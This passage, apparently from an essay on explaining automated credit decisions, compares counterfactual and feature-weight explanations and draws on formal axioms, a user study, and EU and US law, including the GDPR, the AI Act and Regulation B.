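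An interactive tool would let her ask her own questions. Barocas and colleagues mention an existing one, Credit Karma's credit score simulator. With a tool for this lender, she could ask what would happen at 6 percent, or with a different address. If it answered only yes or no, each answer would reveal less than a counterfactual does, but she could combine the answers. By halving the remaining range each time, she could search $20,000 of possible increases and find the balance she needs, to the nearest dollar, in 15 questions. She could find the salary she needs, within $50,000 of possible increases, in another 16, and would then know the whole rule.

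Barocas and colleagues think companies worried about copying and gaming are unlikely to allow much exploration. Huang and Grote's proposed limit on questions might be a reasonable compromise if it were set at, say, ten. That would let a loan applicant test a few realistic plans but not work out the model's exact weights, unless she pooled her answers with other people's. She would also need a full list of the features the lender uses, or she wouldn't know to ask about regions. The list wouldn't show how much each feature counts.

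The lender could also show an auditor the complete rule in confidence and send the applicant a few options. This would remove most of the conflict between completeness and secrecy. But the lender could still steer applicants unless the auditor also examined how the lender chooses its advice. With the rule and a sample of letters to applicants, the auditor could count how often the lender failed to mention a cheaper loan that the applicant nearly qualified for.

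Barocas and colleagues say lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the recipient's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients, because a model may be too complicated to explain well enough for people to make their own plans, and because the lender may have its own interest in what it recommends. Such a duty wouldn't settle which option was best for the applicant, but it would make hiding the 6 percent loan hard to justify. It seems a better remedy for self-dealing than longer letters, because self-dealing comes from the lender's motive, not the number of options.

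### Properties that no method can combine

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study which demands on explanations a single method can meet at the same time. They define nine properties, or axioms, for a method that takes a classifier and a person and returns explanations. Four of them matter most here:

- *Success*: the method always returns at least one explanation.
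- *Novelty*: an explanation mentions only feature values that the person doesn't already have.
- *Strong validity*: anyone with the values in the explanation gets a different decision from this person's, whatever their other features are.
- *Equivalence*: people who get the same decision get the same explanations.

Suppose a lender approves people who have both a job and a guarantor, and refuses everyone else. An applicant has a job but no guarantor. The explanation "a guarantor" is novel, because it mentions only what she lacks, but it isn't strongly valid, because the lender refuses people who have a guarantor and no job. "A job and a guarantor" is strongly valid but not novel, because she already has a job. No explanation has both properties, so a method that requires both must return nothing for her. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee success, novelty and strong validity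 for every classifier and every person.

Novelty also conflicts with equivalence. Some of the people this lender refuses have a job, some have a guarantor, and some have neither, so no value is new to all of them. A method that gives them all the same explanation must therefore mention something that some of them already have, unless its explanations are empty or it sometimes gives none. Amgoud and Cooper find seven such conflicts. They also prove that, for each combination of axioms allowed by these conflicts and by the implications between axioms, some method satisfies it.

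The conflict between novelty and equivalence resembles the one between audit and advice. An auditor wants a description that holds for everyone, while an applicant wants to know what she should change. But the proof covers only the logical form of explanations, not effort or causes. It also applies only to individual methods, so a lender can use two methods and send both results. The applicant would then learn that she needs a guarantor and also that she has to keep her job.

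The axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual. A *necessary* reason is something present whose absence would change the decision, and a *sufficient* reason is something absent whose presence would change it. The table applies them to the applicant with a job and no guarantor.

| Type of reason | Does one always exist? | For this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary: values shared by everyone with the same decision | No | None, since the people refused have no value in common |
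| Local necessary: values of hers that would change the decision if anything else replaced them | No | Having no guarantor |
| Global sufficient: values that guarantee a different decision for anyone | Yes | A job and a guarantor |
| Sceptical sufficient: the same, but only with values new to her | No | None |
| Credulous sufficient: new values that would change her decision if the rest stayed the same | Yes | A guarantor |

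Nearly all existing methods, including Wachter's, return reasons of the last type. Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better. Cognitive science research shows that people like short explanations, and one necessary reason can replace a long list of alternatives. Amgoud and Cooper didn't test the five types on people, however.

Necessary reasons would also be of little help to the applicant with $25,000 in the bank. If the lender considers only salary and savings, she has no necessary reasons, because either could also change for the worse. If the lender adds the bonus for region A, her only necessary reason is that she lives outside that region, since region is the only feature with a single alternative. This explanation is short and very useful to an auditor, but it is poor advice for her.

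### What people do with more information

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested how well people plan with different kinds of explanation. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé showed four skills, rated from zero to five stars. The participant chose up to four courses over three semesters, and the student then applied again. Each course added one star to a skill. A linear model with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the skills made the decisions.

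The plan had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay the rent. Participants earned a bonus of five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, one cent if it took three, and nothing if it failed. The model took no account of the rent or of when the college offered each course, so the researchers could vary whether the explanation suited the student's circumstances. In some tasks, the courses in the explanation could be completed in two semesters. In others they took three, although a different combination would have worked in two.

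The first experiment compared one counterfactual, a résumé that would have succeeded, with a ranked list of the three skills that counted most. The second compared the list with a bar chart that also showed how much each skill counted. The third compared the list with two counterfactuals. Each experiment included 100 or 102 people, who all used both kinds of explanation. In each cell of the table, the figure for the ranked list comes second. The averages for semesters include only successful plans.

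| Compared with the ranked list | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, explanation suited the timetable | Semesters, explanation clashed with it | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% and 77.2% | 2.00 and 2.08 | 2.90 and 2.47 | 74% and 26% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% and 79.2% | 2.09 and 2.06 | 2.62 and 2.52 | 76% and 24% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% and 72.3% | 2.00 and 2.01 | 2.95 and 2.36 | 75% and 25% |

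A single counterfactual got no more students accepted than the list did, and when it clashed with the timetable, it delayed successful students by almost half a semester on average. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely. With the list, they more often noticed that the top skill came too late in the timetable and chose the next one instead. This supports the worry that a precise instruction discourages people from looking for alternatives.

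The list is vaguer than a counterfactual, but it gives the order of the model's weights, which holds for every applicant, while a counterfactual describes one successful profile. People who seek advice can therefore benefit from knowing something about the rule as well as their own case. The bar chart conveyed more about the rule than the list did, but it led to slightly slower plans when there was a clash. Some participants seem to have concentrated too much on the skill with the longest bar.

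Two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 points. They didn't help participants finish sooner in the tasks with a clash, but the researchers had chosen two options for those tasks that both took three semesters. In the third experiment, some tasks offered one option that took two semesters and another that took three. Participants then mostly picked the faster one, and successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for the list. A second option is thus most useful if it differs from the first in a way that matters to the person, but a lender often can't know what matters to them.

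Upadhyay and colleagues regard speed in the tasks with a clash as the most important result, because no real model has complete information about a person's circumstances. That view gives too little weight to failure. More than a quarter of the plans based on the list failed in the third experiment, and a student who couldn't pay the rent might well prefer a slower plan that was more likely to work. The participants also risked only a few cents, and none had been refused anything. The researchers didn't test the list and a counterfactual together, although the two might give people a reliable plan and a way to adapt it.

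Other studies suggest the best kind of explanation depends on the task. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, Wang and Yin found that feature-importance explanations helped people understand a model that predicted reoffending, a subject they knew something about, but found no such effect for a model of forest cover. Celar and Byrne found that people made more accurate decisions of their own when given counterfactuals than when given causal explanations. But in a related study by Warren and colleagues, counterfactuals were no better than causal explanations at helping people predict the AI's decisions.

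Asking people which explanation they like doesn't settle how much to tell them. In all three experiments, about three quarters of participants preferred the more detailed explanation to the list, mostly because it was more specific or easier to read. In the first two experiments, it didn't increase the number of students accepted, and it led to slower plans when it clashed with the timetable. A lender that chose its letters by customer satisfaction would probably pick the single counterfactual over the list, and some of its customers would wait longer than necessary.

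## Which kind of explanation the law requires

In both the EU and the United States, a refused applicant has some legal right to an explanation, so a lender can't choose what its letters say by customer satisfaction alone. Most of the rules require something close to an audit explanation, and they rarely require advice.

The loan example, with the bonus for region A, shows how the rules differ. One letter could tell the applicant who scored $200,000 only that she would have been approved with $5,000 more in the bank. Another could tell her how much weight salary, balance and region carry, and what total she needed.

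### The GDPR before 2025

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can express her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

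Neither article mentions an explanation of the particular decision. Recital 71 includes one among the safeguards, but recitals only help courts interpret an EU law and do not create rights by themselves. Wachter and colleagues therefore concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. They proposed that companies offer counterfactual explanations anyway. Others replied that information can hardly be meaningful if it leaves a person unable to contest the decision.

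### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and reported a score that implied very good credit.

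The CJEU held that Article 15, interpreted using the recital, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The court reasoned that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. Wachter and colleagues were still right that Article 22 does not mention explanations.

The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that she should understand how the company used them. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. But a company can't refuse to explain a model because it is complicated.

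The court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a Wachter-style counterfactual.

The judgment requires an audit explanation. The explanation has to be true of the procedure the company applied, and its main purpose is to let people contest a past decision. The judgment doesn't require advice about the next application or limit the explanation to data that people can change. Causal advice, such as the $10,000 raise, could even mislead the applicant here, because it describes more than the model.

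### Whether one counterfactual is enough

The judgment leaves open whether the sentence about $5,000 would be enough. The sentence is short, true of the model and of the kind the court suggested. But it doesn't tell the applicant that the lender also used her salary and address, and the court wants people to understand which of their data counted. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had stressed that the information must enable people to exercise their rights, according to Mondaq's *What constitutes meaningful information about automated decision-making*. The European consumer organisation BEUC asks for more than one changed value. In its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), the right includes insight into the main parameters, logic and factors behind a decision.

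The sentence alone therefore probably doesn't meet the legal requirement. A letter that listed all three features, with the value of each that would have changed the decision, would be much more likely to meet it.

A description of the weights might also pass, because the court rejected the mere communication of a *complex* formula, and this lender's rule fits in a sentence. The lender should add the applicant's own figures so that she can see how the lender reached $200,000. Disclosing the 941 weights of the network that predicted law students' grades would clearly fail.

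If the lender objects that its weights are a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's data. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Since two well-chosen counterfactuals can reveal the whole rule, a lender might claim secrecy even for the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested.

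The applicant may still have no way to check that the explanation matches the model. An expert in the Austrian case thought the customer should receive the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what the company told her. The CJEU didn't require such a list, but it held that if the Austrian court found that the score Dun & Bradstreet reported differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, the company had to explain why. It also pointed out that people have a separate right to see their personal data and check that the data are correct.

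Regulators enforce these duties. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for automatically refusing credit card applications and failing to explain the refusals properly when customers asked (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information*, 2025).

### When a person signs the refusal

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but for most of the banks' loans in the ECB's workshops, staff used a model's output. A decision can sometimes fall under the rule even if a person approves it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The same reasoning might cover a loan officer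 who almost always follows the bank's own model, although the case concerned an outside agency. It is less likely to cover an officer who reads the file and often disagrees with the score.

A newer EU law on consumer credit, *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), avoids this problem by covering credit assessments that merely involve automated processing. It applies from 20 November 2026. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, a consumer can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, express her view and request a review of the decision. This is again an audit explanation, because it helps her challenge a decision already made. The sentence about $5,000 describes only part of the assessment, so it probably wouldn't be enough, but a plain account of the weights with her own figures probably would be. But the directive excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000.

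### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions by staff. Under Article 86 (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*), a person can ask whoever used a *high-risk* AI system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

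This is also an audit explanation, but it covers the lender's procedure as much as the model. "$5,000 more in the bank" would fail because it doesn't mention that a model was involved. The weights alone would also fail, because they don't show whether an officer could overrule the score. The meaning of "main elements" is less clear. On a narrow reading, the lender could write that an officer refused the loan because of a low score. On a broader reading, it must also name what lowered the score. The broader reading seems better, because the narrow one would let a lender meet its duty without giving the applicant anything to contest. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a court in Sofia has asked the CJEU whether Article 86 entitles a consumer to know how, and with what elements, a provider reached its result.

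The right has no practical effect yet. Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, and the amendments that took effect on 27 July left its wording unchanged, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed delay, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody owes an explanation under Article 86.

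Even then, many applicants may have to wait, because the European Union's amended rules exempt systems in use before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that added a bonus for region A in 2028 would presumably have changed its system's design. The text doesn't settle whether only refitting the same model on newer data would also count as a design change. The lender could argue that the design was the same, while an applicant could reply that different weights produce different decisions.

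Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so if the lender's decision was fully automated, the applicant would rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Specific reasons in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days, and either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

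The lender has to give the principal reasons for its decision. It may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or of a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that she had lived there too briefly. A lender can also comply without offering any advice, although Congress hoped the notices would teach people how to improve their credit as well as discourage discrimination.

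The commentary allows several ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose all of those people have bank balances equal to 30 percent of their salaries, and half of them live in region A. Those in region A then earn $80,000 and the others earn $90,000, which gives the following averages.

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
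|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 75,000 | 85,000 | 10,000 |
| Bank balance | 125,000 | 127,500 | 2,500 |
| Region | 0 | 12,500 | 12,500 |

By this method, her address is the main reason for the refusal and her salary is the second. The letter about $5,000 would name only the factor with the smallest shortfall, so it could break the rule on principal reasons even if it were the best advice available to her. The weights wouldn't satisfy the rule either, because they are the same for every applicant and don't show what counted most against her.

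The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), once had guidance on how these duties apply to complex models. CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that a lender could not excuse itself by saying that its model was too opaque for it to identify those reasons. CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the regulator's sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately describe the real ones.

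The regulator withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, and said it might later reissue some of the guidance, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. Under Regulation B's own appendix, ticking the closest reason on the form is still not enough if it isn't the factor the lender used. For the bonus for region A, the closest item might be "length of residence", which would be false. A lender might now argue that ticking it is enough, because the regulation treats proper use of the forms as compliance, but a form that gives a reason the lender didn't use isn't properly used. The withdrawal makes federal enforcement less likely, but the Act and Regulation B remain in place, and applicants can still sue.

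### A state law that asks for both

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, goes further than any of these rules. It covers automated profiling that contributes to significant decisions, such as those about credit or housing. A person can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data it was based on. If the data were wrong, she can have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. Where feasible, she can also learn what she might have done to get a different decision, and what she might do to get one in future.

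The Act therefore requires both an audit explanation and a recourse recommendation, and it treats past and future actions separately. Recommending the $5,000 deposit might answer the question about the future, provided the applicant can make it and the lender still expects to accept it. She would also need to hear about region A to know why she was refused. The weights would help explain the refusal, but they wouldn't show her which changes she could make.

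A company could argue that advice is not feasible without a causal model of its customers' lives. That is a fair reason not to promise that a $10,000 raise will be enough, but the lender could still mention a deposit, because it can calculate directly how a deposit would affect the score. The Act's main weakness for this applicant is that it exempts banks and data covered by the federal financial privacy law, so she probably couldn't use it against an ordinary bank.

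The table shows how the two letters would probably fare if the lender sent nothing else, assuming that each rule applied to her loan.

| Rule | What it requires | "$5,000 more in the bank" | The weights, in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Audit explanation | Probably not enough | Probably enough, with her own figures |
| Consumer credit directive | Audit explanation | Probably not enough | Probably enough, with her own figures |
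| AI Act, Article 86 | Audit explanation, including the model's role | Not enough | Not enough without the model's role |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The principal reasons, a partial audit explanation | Not enough if salary or region was a principal reason | Not enough |
| Minnesota's privacy act | Both, with advice where feasible | May be enough as advice, but not as the reason | Helps with the reason, but gives no advice |
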